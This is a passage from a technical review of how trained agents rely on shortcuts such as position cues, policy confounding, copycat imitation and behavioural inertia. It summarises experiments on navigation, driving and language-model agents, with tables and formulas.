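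The drawing network had learned what houses look like, so it could fill in parts that the memory did not contain. For example, when an agent had walked along one wall, the plan often showed a second wall parallel to it, as in a corridor. Plans drawn from the untrained network's memory are the right comparison, because the drawing network could use the same knowledge of houses to fill them in.

The same test gave mixed results for agents with a depth camera. The trained agent's memory scored 40.1%, and the untrained network's scored 42.9%. Without the untrained network for comparison, a score of 40% would have looked like good evidence of a map. On a measure that gives equal weight to free and blocked areas, the trained agent scored higher, at 61.8% to 53.1%. An agent that can see may not need to store as detailed a map, since it can look again.

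The blind agents' memory was also selective. A decoder could recover where an agent had been 100 steps earlier to within about 1.0 m, compared with 3.2 m for a decoder given the memory from a different walk. The first decoder did worse for positions on detours, and Wijmans and colleagues conclude that the agent forgets them. Such forgetting would help explain why the probe leaves detours out. But an agent could forget its exact path into a dead end and still remember that the way is closed.

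In the foraging agents, a similar decoding result depended on an extra training signal. Simmons-Edler and colleagues could decode an agent's position 50 to 100 steps into the past and future, but they had trained the agent to predict its own position in addition to earning reward. Without that extra task, decoding fell to chance, but the agents' movement patterns hardly changed, though they performed worse in large arenas. The blind agents were not trained on this task, but they received their position as an input.

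### Changing the memory to see whether the agent uses it

A decoder can find information in the agent's memory that the agent never uses. The transplant shows more, because the probe acts on the memory, but the probe was trained separately to read it. To find out what the original agent uses, the researchers would have to change part of its memory and watch what it does next.

Other studies have disrupted the internal workings of sighted agents. Dwivedi, Roig and colleagues (2022), in *What do navigation agents learn about their environment?*, found that switching off individual neurons could change an agent's behaviour dramatically. Jin and Jia (2025), in *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments*, trained a recurrent agent that sees only the 3×3 squares around it in a 10×10 maze. Disturbing the parts of its memory that best matched the shape of its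 paths doubled the length of its routes and halved its success rate.

These results show that the network depends on the altered parts, but the objection to the memory-budget test also applies here, because altering the network puts it in an unfamiliar state.

Feng and colleagues propose a test that avoids much of this problem by comparing two runs in which the robot is in the same physical state at the same junction but has hit different walls on the way. By their definition, the robot has a route memory if its choice shifts in the direction that fits its history. The part of their network that chooses actions receives what the network has learned from collisions as a separate list of 32 numbers, so an analyst can swap only that list between the two runs.

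One could swap the memories of two blind house agents that are at the same position with the same goal, where one has found a dead end to the east and the other a dead end to the west. If each agent then avoided the side that the other had found closed, the memory would be guiding the choice. General damage to the network would be unlikely to produce that pattern, since it gives no reason to expect the two agents to err in opposite directions.

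## Agents that use position or floor type as a cue

The blind house agents stored what they had learned about a building in an internal memory. An agent can also store information in its own position, and may then need no internal memory. Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021) tested for this in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*. They answer six questions that an analyst might ask about an agent, each with an experiment. Three of the experiments concern agents that may depend on the wrong thing: the floor, their position, or the part of a room where rewards usually appear.

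### Two agents with the same record

In the first experiment, grass-sand, the agent walks up a T-shaped maze and collects a reward at the end of one arm. The floor is either grass or sand, and in the ordinary mazes its type always indicates which side the reward is on. For example, the floor might be sand when the reward is on the left and grass when it is on the right.

Déletang and colleagues trained one agent only on mazes where the floor type indicated the reward's location. They trained a second agent on both these mazes and others where the floor type did not predict the location. In the first kind of maze, both agents reached the reward nearly every time, so their results did not tell them apart. When the researchers moved the reward independently of the floor, the second agent still reached it nearly every time, but the first reached it only about half the time because it had been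 following the floor.

The difference between the two results is the difference between conditioning on a variable and setting it. Conditioning means selecting the runs in which the reward happened to be on the left and counting how often the agent went left. Setting means putting the reward on the left, whatever the floor, and counting again. Pearl's notation for setting is "do":

P(left | reward left) = Σ P(left | floor, reward left) × P(floor | reward left)

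P(left | do(reward left)) = Σ P(left | floor, reward left) × P(floor)

Both sums run over the two floor types, and only the weights differ. When the analyst conditions on the reward being on the left, the floor must be sand, so sand has weight 1 and grass has weight 0. When the analyst sets the reward's position, the floor is still equally likely to be sand or grass, so each has weight 1/2. The next table applies the formulas to two idealised agents.

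| Agent | Goes left: sand, reward left | Goes left: grass, reward left | Conditioning on "reward left" | Setting "reward left" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the floor | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Follows the reward | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two agents differ only in the column for grass with the reward on the left. That combination never occurs in the ordinary mazes, so conditioning on those mazes gives the column no weight, and no number of ordinary runs would distinguish the agents.

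### A cue stored in the agent's position

The second experiment, floor-memory, uses a task that seems to need memory. The floor at the start indicates which arm holds the reward, but the agent can no longer see that floor when it has to choose. An agent with internal memory and an agent without it both solved the task.

The agent without memory used its position as an external memory of the cue, which was the type of floor. It walked to one side of the corridor after one floor type and to the opposite side after the other. At the junction, it turned towards the side it was already on.

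To test this, Déletang and colleagues let each agent set off and then pushed it to the opposite wall.

| Situation | Agent with internal memory | Agent without internal memory |
|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | nearly always succeeds | nearly always succeeds |
| Pushed across, after one cue | 0.996 | 0.107 |
| Pushed across, after the other cue | 0.996 | 0.004 |

After the push, the agent picked the wrong arm nearly every time, as expected if it was using its position to choose. If the push had only confused it, it would have picked the correct arm about half the time. The memory-budget test on the blind house agents did not separate its two possible explanations in this way, because a lost memory and an unfamiliar state would both have made performance worse.

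The figures are estimates from 1,000 runs, calculated with a flat prior, which treats every success rate as equally likely. With s successes in n runs, the estimate is (s + 1)/(n + 2), so 250 successes in 250 runs would give 251/252, or 0.996, and no successes would give 1/252, or 0.004. If each figure rests on about a quarter of the runs, the agent with memory never failed and the other agent never succeeded after the second cue. The researchers give no confidence intervals, but the standard error for 0.107 would be about 0.02, far too small to matter for differences of this size.

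### Rewards in untrained quarters

In the third experiment, pick-up, an agent collects a reward in a room. One agent trained with rewards in only some quarters of the room. Its success rate was 0.986 under familiar conditions but fell to as low as 0.230 when the reward appeared in a quarter where the agent had never found one.

The drop in success rate shows that the agent's policy does not work throughout the room. If the designer intended it to, the agent has learned an environment shortcut. But we can't identify the shortcut from the success rate alone. The agent might search only the familiar quarters, or it might see the reward in a new quarter and fail to approach it. Its paths would help to distinguish these explanations, because an agent that searches only the familiar quarters would enter a new one only by accident.

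### When observation is enough

Déletang and colleagues write that their questions "cannot be addressed by pure observation alone". This is true of the grass-sand mazes, but only because the floor type and the reward matched perfectly, so the two agents behaved identically in every ordinary maze. If one maze in twenty had broken the match, 1,000 unprompted runs would have included about 50 in which the agents went different ways, and the analyst could have examined those runs.

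The second formula above, the adjustment formula, uses such exceptions. It predicts the result of an intervention from observations, provided every combination of floor and reward occurs and the floor is the only thing linking the reward's location to the agent's choice. An analyst who hasn't recorded the floor can't apply the formula. An experiment that moves the reward at random doesn't need either condition to hold.

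In floor-memory, an agent that has no memory and can't see the cue at the junction must be getting the cue from something it can see there. A similar argument from the agent's design ruled out a record of tried exits for DQN++ in Coin Collector. The push then shows that the agent uses its position. The push was more necessary for the agent with memory, because that agent could also have used its position, and its record of successes would have been the same either way.

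A tester can detect a position shortcut by placing rewards in all four quarters of the environment and seeing where the agent fails. This requires no elaborate experiment or causal theory, only test cases chosen to lack the suspect feature.

So the claim holds for the situations in the report but not for every record of behaviour. Observation can't distinguish between competing explanations when they predict the same behaviour in every recorded case. This is common with trained agents, because training tends to remove the mistakes and detours where the predictions would differ.

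### Guessing what to change

The analyst's choice of what to change limits what an experiment can find. In grass-sand, moving the reward separates it from everything else in the maze at once, so the test would have shown that the first agent wasn't following the reward even if nobody had thought of the floor. But the analyst has to suspect the floor to find out that the agent was following it.

A wrong guess about how the agent stores the cue can also lead the analyst to a wrong conclusion. An agent in floor-memory that could turn on the spot might remember the cue by facing slightly left or right as it walked. Pushing it to the opposite wall would leave its heading unchanged, so it would still turn the correct way at the junction, and the analyst would wrongly conclude that it had an internal memory.

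*Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Kekić, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that reduces the guesswork. The method adds a small random shift to each action of a trained agent, records the total reward, and fits a model that condenses each run into a single number, chosen to account for how the shifts change the reward. The fitted model shows which features of the run contribute most to this number, and when.

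One agent had to swing a pendulum upright. It did better swinging clockwise than anticlockwise, even though the task is symmetrical and the starting positions were evenly spread. The method revealed this difference without anyone having to suspect it in advance.

The analyst still has to decide which features to record. Kekić and colleagues note that agents with image inputs may need an extra step to turn the images into features. They also change only the agent's actions. Small changes might rarely move an agent across the corridor in floor-memory, and no change to its actions would separate the reward from the floor in grass-sand.

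### How much memory the surroundings can replace

In floor-memory, the agent without memory did as well as the agent with memory, as long as nobody pushed it. Martin, Mince and colleagues give a way to measure such savings in memory in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (2026). They define an artifact as an observation that guarantees the agent observed some other particular thing earlier. In their example, a reader who sees a folded page corner knows she has already seen that page unfolded. They prove that one can drop at least one observation from any history that contains an artifact and still predict the next observation equally well.

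Under one definition, an agent externalises memory if agents of the same design and no greater capacity do worse in a copy of the environment without artifacts. In experiments using this definition, capacity meant the number of adjustable weights. The agents searched for a goal in a 13×13 grid, saw at most the 3×3 block of cells around them, and chose each move from the current observation alone.

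When the shortest path to the goal was drawn on the floor, a simple agent with 16 weights per action earned more reward than one with 64 weights and no path. Without the path, agents of this type with fewer than 256 weights never reached the goal. In another version, the agent left a gradually fading trail. An agent with 256 weights and a trail did at least as well as a larger agent without one. The agents learned to use the path or trail even though they were rewarded only for reaching the goal.

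Only the trail is external memory in this report's sense, because it records where the agent has been. The drawn path was there from the start and works more like a signpost. Martin and colleagues also found savings when they drew geometric landmarks instead of a path, which suggests some of the benefit comes from making places easier to tell apart.

A trail marks where the agent has walked, whatever policy it follows, but position is a less dependable record. In floor-memory, standing by the left wall reveals the cue only as long as the agent always walks to the left wall after one cue and to the right wall after the other.

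### How a settled policy makes position informative

In *Bad Habits*, Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) explain how training leads to this kind of dependence, which they call policy confounding. Early in training, an agent tries many actions and reaches each place by many routes. As its policy settles, it repeats a few routes, and its location begins to predict things that previously only its history could predict. A network that trains on those routes can earn the same reward without using the history.

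The definition again compares conditioning with setting. Suppose the network uses only part of the available information, such as the agent's current location. Conditioning on the location means averaging the reward that follows a certain action there over the visits that the agent's own policy produces. Setting the location means placing the agent there and considering every history compatible with it, including histories the policy never produces. The policy has confounded the information that the network uses if the reward, or the prediction of what the agent will encounter next, can differ between the two cases.

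The main example is the Frozen T-Maze. The agent sees a green or purple signal at the start, and the far end of the maze has a goal of each colour. The agent receives a reward of 1 for entering the goal that matches the signal and −1 for entering the other, with a small penalty for each step. It always sees its location but sees the signal only at the start. Its input includes its last ten observations, so it can look back at the signal.

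There are several shortest routes to each goal. Suppose the agent settles on an upper route after green and a lower one after purple. From its second step on, its location reveals the signal. If the two signals are equally common, entering the green goal has these average rewards, leaving out the step penalty:

| How the agent came to be at the green goal | Signal was green | Signal was purple | Average reward |
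|---|---|---|---|
| By its own policy | always | never | 1 |
| Someone placed it there | half the time | half the time | 0 |

In grass-sand, the designers made the floor match the reward, whereas in the Frozen T-Maze the agent's own behaviour makes the location match the signal. An analyst who inspected the maze for misleading features would therefore find none.

### What happened on the ice

Suau and colleagues trained agents in the ordinary maze and tested them in a version where a patch of ice in the middle makes agents slip between the upper and lower sides. They used PPO, a training method that learns only from recent runs of the current policy. At first the agents improved in both mazes. Then, as they settled on particular routes, their reward fell in the icy maze but stayed high in the ordinary one.

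The researchers checked the cause with a history ablation. They gave the network the same ten observations twice, once with the true signal and once with the other colour, and measured how much its action probabilities changed. After 10,000 training steps, changing the colour had a large effect near the goals, where the agent has to choose between them. After 100,000 steps, it had an effect only at the start. The agent had learned to use its memory of the signal and then stopped using it, though the signal was still in its input.

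An agent with a memory may therefore still use its position to record a cue. This also limits what we can learn from tests that shorten an agent's internal memory. In the ordinary maze, this agent would perform just as well if an analyst removed the signal from its history after the first move. The analyst might conclude that the task needs no memory, when the agent has found a way to do without memory that works only on its usual routes.

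The agent's policy is optimal in the ordinary maze, but it becomes a shortcut if the agent is also supposed to cope with slips, pushes or unusual starting points. Suau and colleagues call this ability out-of-trajectory generalisation, because it involves taking other routes through a familiar environment. The ice is there only to force the agent onto one of these routes.

The wall-follower in Coin Collector also relies on a cue that its own policy makes informative. Its previous command reveals which exits it has tried only as long as it tries them in its usual order. If an analyst moved it to another room, as in the displacement test proposed for text-game agents, it might lose time in a branch it had already explored, but it would still find the coin if the step limit allowed. By contrast, an agent that slips on the ice and relies on its location ends up at the wrong goal. To predict whether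 an agent will fail, an analyst therefore needs to know what happens after the cue misleads it, as well as whether it relies on the cue.

### Keys, diversions and timers

Two further experiments have the same structure. In Key2Door, the agent collects a key near one end of a corridor and then opens a door at the other end. During training, it always starts near the key and picks it up before approaching the door, so it can stop checking whether it has the key. In the test, it starts near the door without the key.

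In Diversion, the agent sees its row and column and doesn't need to know anything about the past. The best route stays in the top row, so the agent can learn to ignore which row it is in. A diversion sign then sends it into the bottom row. Policy confounding can therefore affect an agent that sees everything it needs, and a history ablation would not reveal it.

An agent's own policy can also lead it to rely on an irrelevant cue. Suau and colleagues describe a maze with a visible timer in which the agent always starts in the same place. Once the agent repeats the same moves in every run, it can infer its position from the timer and could choose every move that way. A single delay would then cause it to make every later move in the wrong place. This example is theoretical, but they cite earlier work in which agents used game timers and background clouds as cues.

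### Keeping older and stranger experience

The remedies in *Bad Habits* all widen the range of situations the agent learns from. DQN, the method used to train the Coin Collector agents, can learn from a store of earlier experience that includes runs of older, less settled policies. When the store held 100,000 steps, DQN agents did as well in the altered versions of all three environments as in the originals, even long after their policies had settled. When it held only 10,000 steps in the Frozen T-Maze, the old runs dropped out and performance on the ice declined.

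More randomness also helped. DQN agents with the small store coped with the ice if they kept taking a random action 10% of the time, as did PPO agents if the environment replaced 20% of their actions with random ones. In Key2Door, however, adding randomness did not solve the problem.

A likely reason is that random moves hardly ever take an agent all the way to the door without the key. In a similar corridor in *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025), an agent that takes the best action only 90% of the time still has the key on 99.9% of its visits to the place next to the door. An agent could train for a long time at that level of noise and see very few cases in which its habit fails.

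Too much randomness changes which policy is best, and exploring is dangerous in some applications. Suau and colleagues present these remedies as partial and make no claim about how often policy confounding occurs outside the small grid worlds they designed to expose it.

### What the advantage function changes

*Breaking Habits* examines the choice of how to measure an action's outcome during training. Methods such as PPO and REINFORCE raise or lower the probability of each action the agent tried in proportion to this measure. The measure can be the Q-value, which is the expected total discounted reward after the action, or the advantage, which is the Q-value minus the average value of the agent's situation.

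On average over all possible runs, the two measures lead to the same change in the policy. In practice each update uses a small batch of runs, and then the choice can matter. Suau considers an agent whose network takes in only its location, while the Q-values come from actual runs and so reflect whether the agent had the key. If s is the full situation, a the action and Φ(s) the part of s that the network uses, then

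A(s, a) = (1 − P(s, a | Φ(s))) × (Q(s, a) − Q̃),

where Q̃ is the average Q-value of all the other combinations of situation and action that look the same to the network. The first factor shrinks as the combination becomes more common. Common experiences therefore have less influence on the network, and rare ones have more.

The next table gives Suau's values for moving right when the agent is next to the door. This move opens the door only if the agent has the key.

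| Chance of taking the best action | Share of visits with the key | Q-value with key | Q-value without key | Advantage with key | Advantage without key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.832 | 1 | 0 | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 0.7 | 0.982 | 1 | 0 | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| 0.9 | 0.999 | 1 | 0 | 0.006 | −0.994 |

In the first row, the average value of the location is 0.695. Subtracting it from 1 and from 0 gives advantages of 0.305 and −0.695. With Q-values, each successful move right counts for 1 and each attempt without the key counts for 0, so the failed attempts have no effect on the policy and never discourage the agent from moving right without the key. With advantages, a failed attempt counts strongly against moving right. The common successes also count for less and less as the policy settles, so they no longer outweigh the rare failures.

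PPO agents trained on advantages did well in both the ordinary and the altered versions of Key2Door, the Frozen T-Maze and Diversion. Those trained on Q-values did badly in the altered versions. Larger batches helped the Q-value agents in Key2Door and Diversion, where a larger sample is more likely to include the rare cases, but made little difference in the Frozen T-Maze.

These results seem to contradict *Bad Habits*, in which PPO agents failed even though PPO uses advantages by default. Suau attributes this to most PPO implementations rescaling the advantages in each batch to a standard size, which undoes the weighting. When he switched the rescaling on, agents again failed in the altered versions of the environment. A small software detail can therefore determine whether an agent uses the key or its location, even though its behaviour in the ordinary corridor looks the same.

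The weighting may not be the whole explanation in the Frozen T-Maze. The Q-value agents ended up always taking the top route after green and the bottom route after purple, whereas the advantage agents kept using a variety of routes. When routes vary, an agent's location doesn't reveal the signal, so the agent has to remember it. The advantage may have helped mainly by keeping the routes varied. For an analyst with only a record of behaviour, a fixed route for each signal is a useful warning because it lets the agent rely on its location instead of remembering the signal, though it doesn't prove that the agent has stopped using the signal.

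Suau tested only these three simple environments and says that the advantage offers no guarantee. The formula also assumes that the Q-values come at least partly from actual runs. If they came only from a network that also ignored the key, they would not reflect whether the agent had it.

### Starting training runs in unusual places

A more recent remedy, Explore-Go, changes where the agent starts in each training run. In *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2026) let a separate policy explore for a random number of steps at the start of each run. The agent then takes over where the exploration ended and learns only from what happens after that.

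A cross-shaped grid in which the agent has to reach the centre illustrates the problem. In each of four training versions, the agent starts at the end of a different arm and the background has a different colour. On the best routes, the colour always predicts the right move. An ordinary PPO agent learned all four versions perfectly but failed on a white background. From other starting points, the right move for a given colour varies, and agents trained with Explore-Go coped much better with the new background.

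Explore-Go also improved results on unseen versions of larger tasks, including a maze that the agent sees in first person. In a grid of four rooms, however, a method that explored throughout training covered more of the environment than Explore-Go but generalised less well. It also estimated less accurately how good each situation was, and Weltevrede and colleagues suspect that this held back its generalisation.

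Explore-Go would not solve the Frozen T-Maze without changes. When the agent can see only part of its environment, the method erases the agent's history at the end of the exploration phase, as if the run had started there. The signal appears only at the start of the maze, so an agent whose history was erased halfway along would not remember it and could only guess which goal to enter. A version for this task would have to move the agent off its usual route without erasing its memory of the signal, as the ice does.

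## Agents that repeat their previous action

The agents that came to rely on their position had learned from reward, but an agent can also learn from recordings of an expert. In behavioural cloning, the simplest way to do this, a network learns to predict the expert's action at each step from what the expert saw. It gets no reward and doesn't act during training. Afterwards, it controls a car or robot by taking the actions it predicts.

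Agents trained this way often learn to repeat their previous action. An agent that always does this has the most regular bigram table possible, because each action is followed only by itself. In Coin Collector, a regular table came from a rule that solved the games, but here it is a sign of a shortcut.

### Cars that stay stopped

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, trained policies in a driving simulator to imitate an expert program that could read the position of every car and pedestrian. The policies received one camera image, the car's speed and a navigation command, such as "take the next left". They had no record of past actions, but the speed partly made up for that, since a stationary car was probably not accelerating a moment earlier.

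A car waiting at a red light stands still for many frames and pulls away in one. A speed of zero therefore predicts "no throttle" almost perfectly, and the policies learned to rely on it. They stopped too often and had trouble starting again. Codevilla and colleagues call this the inertia problem. They counted the trips that failed because the car had stood still, without using the throttle, for at least the last eight seconds before time ran out. The share of these failures rose with the amount of training data. Extra hours of ordinary driving mostly add examples of situations that are already common.

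The remedy was to make the network also predict the car's speed, so that it would learn visual cues to speed, such as free road ahead or the state of a traffic light. In an unfamiliar town with new weather, this raised the success rate from 66% to 90% on empty streets and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, though some cars still got stuck.

### More information and worse driving

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, describe the general problem with the example of a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network that sees the dashboard can predict braking from the light and ignore the pedestrian in the road. When it drives, the light stays off until it brakes, so it has no reason to brake. A network that can't see the dashboard has to learn about pedestrians.

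In one experiment, networks learned to imitate an expert in several control tasks and video games, with or without the expert's previous action as an input. In Pong, the network given the previous action predicted the expert's moves in new recordings better than the network without it, but scored fewer points when it played.

They also cite an experiment in which another team trained driving policies with and without the car's past positions. The policy with this history had the lower prediction error on new recordings, 0.834 against 0.989. But it drove only about half as far as the policy without it, with an average of 2.94 interventions against 1.30, and 6.49 collisions against 3.38. The experiment shows that one policy can predict recordings more accurately than another and still drive worse.

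### An expert who repeats 95% of actions

Suppose a driver brakes at every step when a light is red and accelerates at every step when it is green. The light has a 5% chance of changing at each step, whatever the car does. In a recording of 1,000 steps, the light changes about 50 times, and the driver repeats the previous action in the other roughly 950 steps.

A copycat policy, which always repeats the previous action, correctly predicts 95% of the actions in this recording. A second policy looks at the light but misreads it 8% of the time, so it gets 92% right. Training for accuracy favours the copycat, and so does testing on new recordings of the same driver.

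A copycat agent, which repeats the previous action in its input, predicts a recorded driver's actions well because that input comes from the recording. When the light changes, the agent makes one mistake, but its next input contains the driver's new action, so it is right again. When the agent itself is driving, the previous action in its input is its own, so if it starts at a red light, it keeps braking forever, even after the light turns green.

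If the copycat does what the expert would do with probability *a* at one step, it does so at the next step with probability 0.95*a* + 0.05(1 − *a*). If it starts with the correct action, this probability falls to (1 + 0.9ⁿ)/2 after n steps.

| Steps since the start | Copycat on a recording | Copycat driving | Policy that reads the light, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% | 92% |
| 5 | 95% | 80% | 92% |
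| 10 | 95% | 67% | 92% |
| 20 | 95% | 56% | 92% |
| 50 | 95% | 50% | 92% |

The expert repeats its previous action 95% of the time and the copycat 100%, so their bigram tables look much alike. A high repetition rate is not enough to identify a copycat, because a good driver also repeats most actions. An analyst can distinguish the policies using only recordings, by scoring just the steps at which the expert changes action. The copycat gets none of these steps right, while the policy that uses the light gets 92%.

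### Clones that are more predictable than their expert

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) named the copycat problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. They expected it wherever the expert's actions are strongly correlated over time and the agent can work out past actions from its observations. They tested this on six simulated robots, with clones that received the robot's joint positions at the last two steps. The two sets of positions show how fast the joints are moving, which is needed to control the robot, but they also reveal the expert's previous action.

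For each of the six robots, the researchers trained a separate network to predict the next action from the previous nine actions alone. This extends a bigram table to longer histories and continuous actions. Every clone was more predictable than the expert it had imitated. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, the prediction error for the clone was one-eighth of that for the expert. The more predictable a clone was compared with its expert, the less reward it tended to earn.

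That correlation doesn't show which causes which, because a robot that has fallen over may also become predictable. Wen and colleagues' remedy is better evidence. They trained a second network to guess the previous action from the clone's internal representation, and trained the clone to prevent it from guessing correctly. The second network also received the next action, so the clone had to discard only the information about the previous action that the next action didn't already provide.

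This change alone made the Hopper clone's error in predicting the expert on new recordings about ten times larger, but it raised the clone's reward from 293 to 683. Adding a penalty on the amount of information the clone could use raised the reward to 1,086, compared with 1,780 for the expert. Removing the history would not have worked as well, because in five of the six robots, clones that saw only the current positions did worse than ordinary clones that saw two steps.

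*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) still describes these failures as a persistent problem in imitation learning. It notes that the only general remedy is to ask the expert what to do in the situations the agent gets into, which is demanding, and that each case has otherwise needed its own remedy. Nobody has shown that a remedy designed for one case works for another.

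### Walking straight on after leaving the route

In the driving example, the copycat's repetition matters only when the driver should change action. *MOON* (2026) measures repetition in such situations for agents that follow written directions through simulated buildings. An agent can move forward 25 cm, turn 15° left or right, or stop. It chooses several of these actions at a time, based on the directions and its current and past camera views.

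The researchers tested four existing policies, NaVIDA, NaVILA, StreamVLN and Uni-NaVid, on 600 tasks in unfamiliar buildings, without retraining them. They counted an agent as having left the route once it was more than 2 m away from it. When an agent had just stepped forward, they recorded how often its next group of actions contained no turn. For comparison, they recorded what an expert that knew the shortest path would do from the same position over the same number of steps. They also ran the policy again after clearing its history, so that it had only the directions and the current view.

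| Where the agent is | Moments tested | Expert goes on without turning | Policy with its history | Policy with history cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the route | 946 | 31.0% | 49.5% | 20.4% |
| Just after leaving it | 726 | 1.9% | 48.1% | 10.9% |
| At least ten steps later | 538 | 4.8% | 46.8% | 9.3% |

The rate at which the policies repeat their previous action hardly changes when they leave the route, but the expert's rate falls from 31.0% to 1.9%, because an agent that has gone the wrong way nearly always has to turn. The problem is therefore visible only when we compare the policies with the expert at the same positions, not in a table of the policies' actions alone.

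The expert knows the route and the policies don't, so part of the gap between them could come from the policies not knowing where to go. Clearing the history tests for another cause, because it gives the policy no new information. The policies then turned much more often, which means that the history had been making them turn less. This effect is called behavioural inertia. Stops were counted as going on without turning, but counting them as turns lowers the 48.1% only to 44.9%.

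More turning also led to more success. Starting from 915 points just after a deviation, the policies reached the goal 13.7% of the time with their history and 28.6% without it. From 1,465 points on the route, clearing the history instead reduced success from 76.0% to 48.3%. Both effects held for all four policies. Comparing only average scores over whole tasks would have combined the two effects.

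### The content of the history and its length

One explanation is that the views from the wrong corridor mislead the agent. The researchers tested this and other explanations by giving the policies altered histories at 779 points, each at least ten steps after a deviation. The policies succeeded from 26.3% of these points when the history was cleared. The next table shows how far success fell below that level with each kind of history.

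| History the policy receives | Loss of success, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| its own, complete | 13.2 |
| its own, in shuffled order | 13.0 |
| from another building, same length | 12.5 |
| its own, ending when it left the route | 10.0 |
| copies of the current view, same length | 8.7 |
| random noise, same length | 7.7 |
| its own, last two steps only | 3.5 |
| from another building, four steps only | 1.4 |

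Removing the views from after the deviation recovered only about a quarter of the loss, so those views are not the main cause. After a deviation, shuffling the history or replacing it with one from another building made little difference. But on the route, shuffling lowered success by 5 to 11 points, depending on the policy, and using another building's history lowered it by 6 to 20. The policies therefore use the content of their history when they are on the route.

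Histories from other buildings give the clearest evidence that length has an effect. None of them describes the agent's own walk, yet a complete history lowers performance by 12.5 points, and four steps lower it by 1.4. Full-length noise still causes more than half of the original loss. The remaining 5.5 points must depend on something in the images, perhaps just that they look like real rooms.

Shuffling and swapping also change the agent's input, but they brought almost no improvement, so the benefit of clearing doesn't come from just any change to the input. This needed checking because the agent reached these points by making a mistake, and any change might have helped just by making it act differently.

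History length needs careful interpretation for NaVIDA and NaVILA, because they use only eight and seven past images, respectively, sampled evenly from the whole history. Once the history exceeds that number, lengthening it spreads the images over more time but doesn't add any. Just after a deviation, shuffling the history changed the rate of going on without turning by less than four points when averaged over all four policies, but it reduced NaVILA's rate from 68.7% to 48.4% and raised Uni-NaVid's from 52.1% to 73.0%, so the order of the history clearly affects what each of these two policies does.

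Behavioural inertia and the copycat problem look alike in a bigram table, but their mechanisms seem to differ. A copycat policy reads its last action from the history, so substituting a history from another building should have made these policies repeat that history's last action. Their average rate of going straight on barely changed, which would be surprising for copycats unless the substituted histories also tended to end in a forward step.

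The researchers suggest that the agent uses the presence and length of its history as a cue. In expert recordings, an agent with a long history has been following the route successfully, so it seldom has to turn back. The cue fails once the agent makes its own mistakes. This resembles policy confounding, except that here the expert's behaviour makes the cue informative.

If so, training on mistakes should weaken the dependence, and there is some evidence that it does. For a fifth policy, the researchers trained a second network to detect when the agent had left the route and a third to take over and find the way from there.

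| What happens when the agent seems lost | Success |
|---|---|
| nothing | 63.8% |
| clear the history | 65.6% |
| keep the history, recovery network takes over | 67.4% |
| clear the history, recovery network takes over | 69.0% |

The difference between the last two rows is small enough to be chance, so a network trained to recover may still perform well with a long history. The timing of the clearing matters more, since clearing the history equally often but at random moments, without the recovery network, reduced success to 58.2%.

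### Language models that imitate their own replies

Language-model agents, which receive a transcript of everything they have done, show a similar habit. According to *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (Wan, Cao and colleagues, 2026), these models treat their own earlier replies as examples to imitate. On eight tasks, including mazes, household chores and online shopping, the model Qwen3-8B averaged 54.4 with its full history, 64.9 with only the last six rounds, and 68.9 when the researchers periodically cleared all but the latest round. GPT-4o-mini gained less, and in the household and shopping tasks it did best with its full history.

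The quality of the history may have little effect on this habit, much as with the navigation agents. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) measures how closely a model's final answer resembles its previous one, and finds the same distribution of similarity after good and bad conversations.

### Changing what an agent has stored

Some language-model agents also store experience from earlier tasks. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, tested whether these agents use it. The underlying models stay fixed, and the agent improves only because the system adds relevant entries from the store to its instructions. These entries are either raw step-by-step records of earlier successes or condensed rules drawn from successes and failures, such as advice to refine a search that keeps returning the wrong person.

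The researchers emptied the raw records, shuffled their steps, or replaced them with records of unrelated tasks. They also emptied the condensed rules, corrupted some of their words, or replaced them with irrelevant statements or strings of symbols. They made these changes in four agent systems with 13 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3 models of several sizes. The nine sets of tasks covered factual questions, mathematics, household chores in a text-based world, and using websites.

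Changing the raw records usually reduced success substantially, while changing the rules made little difference. The next table gives results on the 134 household chores for a system in which several agents work together.

| Model | Change to the stored experience | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | human-selected records replaced with unrelated ones | 78.4% | 47.8% |
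| Qwen3-235B | agents' own records emptied | 78.4% | 71.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | rules replaced with symbols | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | steps in the agents' own records shuffled | 75.4% | 47.0% |

Qwen3-235B completed one fewer task out of 134 when the rules were replaced with symbols, and 41 fewer when the records were replaced with unrelated ones. In a different system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 53 of 100 factual questions correctly with intact rules and between 47 and 56 with altered ones, differences that could easily be due to chance.

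Raw records did not matter on every task. On one set of questions that require combining several facts, Qwen3-32B scored 62 with intact records, 65 with empty ones and 63 with shuffled or unrelated ones. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model already had enough information to answer without the records.

One of the four systems stores only rules. Removing them reduced Gemini 2.5 Flash's success on all four groups of website tasks, but corrupting them or replacing them with symbols had almost no effect. The agent seemed to benefit from having some text where the rules normally go, regardless of its content. This resembles how the navigation policies responded to a history of noise, though in that case the effect was harmful.

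### Ignoring a written rule and having no rule

It would be tempting to conclude that these agents imitate examples and don't follow general rules. The experiments don't establish that, for several reasons.

An agent may ignore a written rule because it already behaves that way without being told. A capable model doesn't need a note telling it to refine a bad search, so replacing the note with symbols doesn't change its behaviour. The corrupted rules were also often still readable. In the example Zhao and colleagues print, random markers replace a few words, but the advice to look up an exact name is still intact. The irrelevant statements and the symbols are therefore better tests of whether an agent needs the rules.

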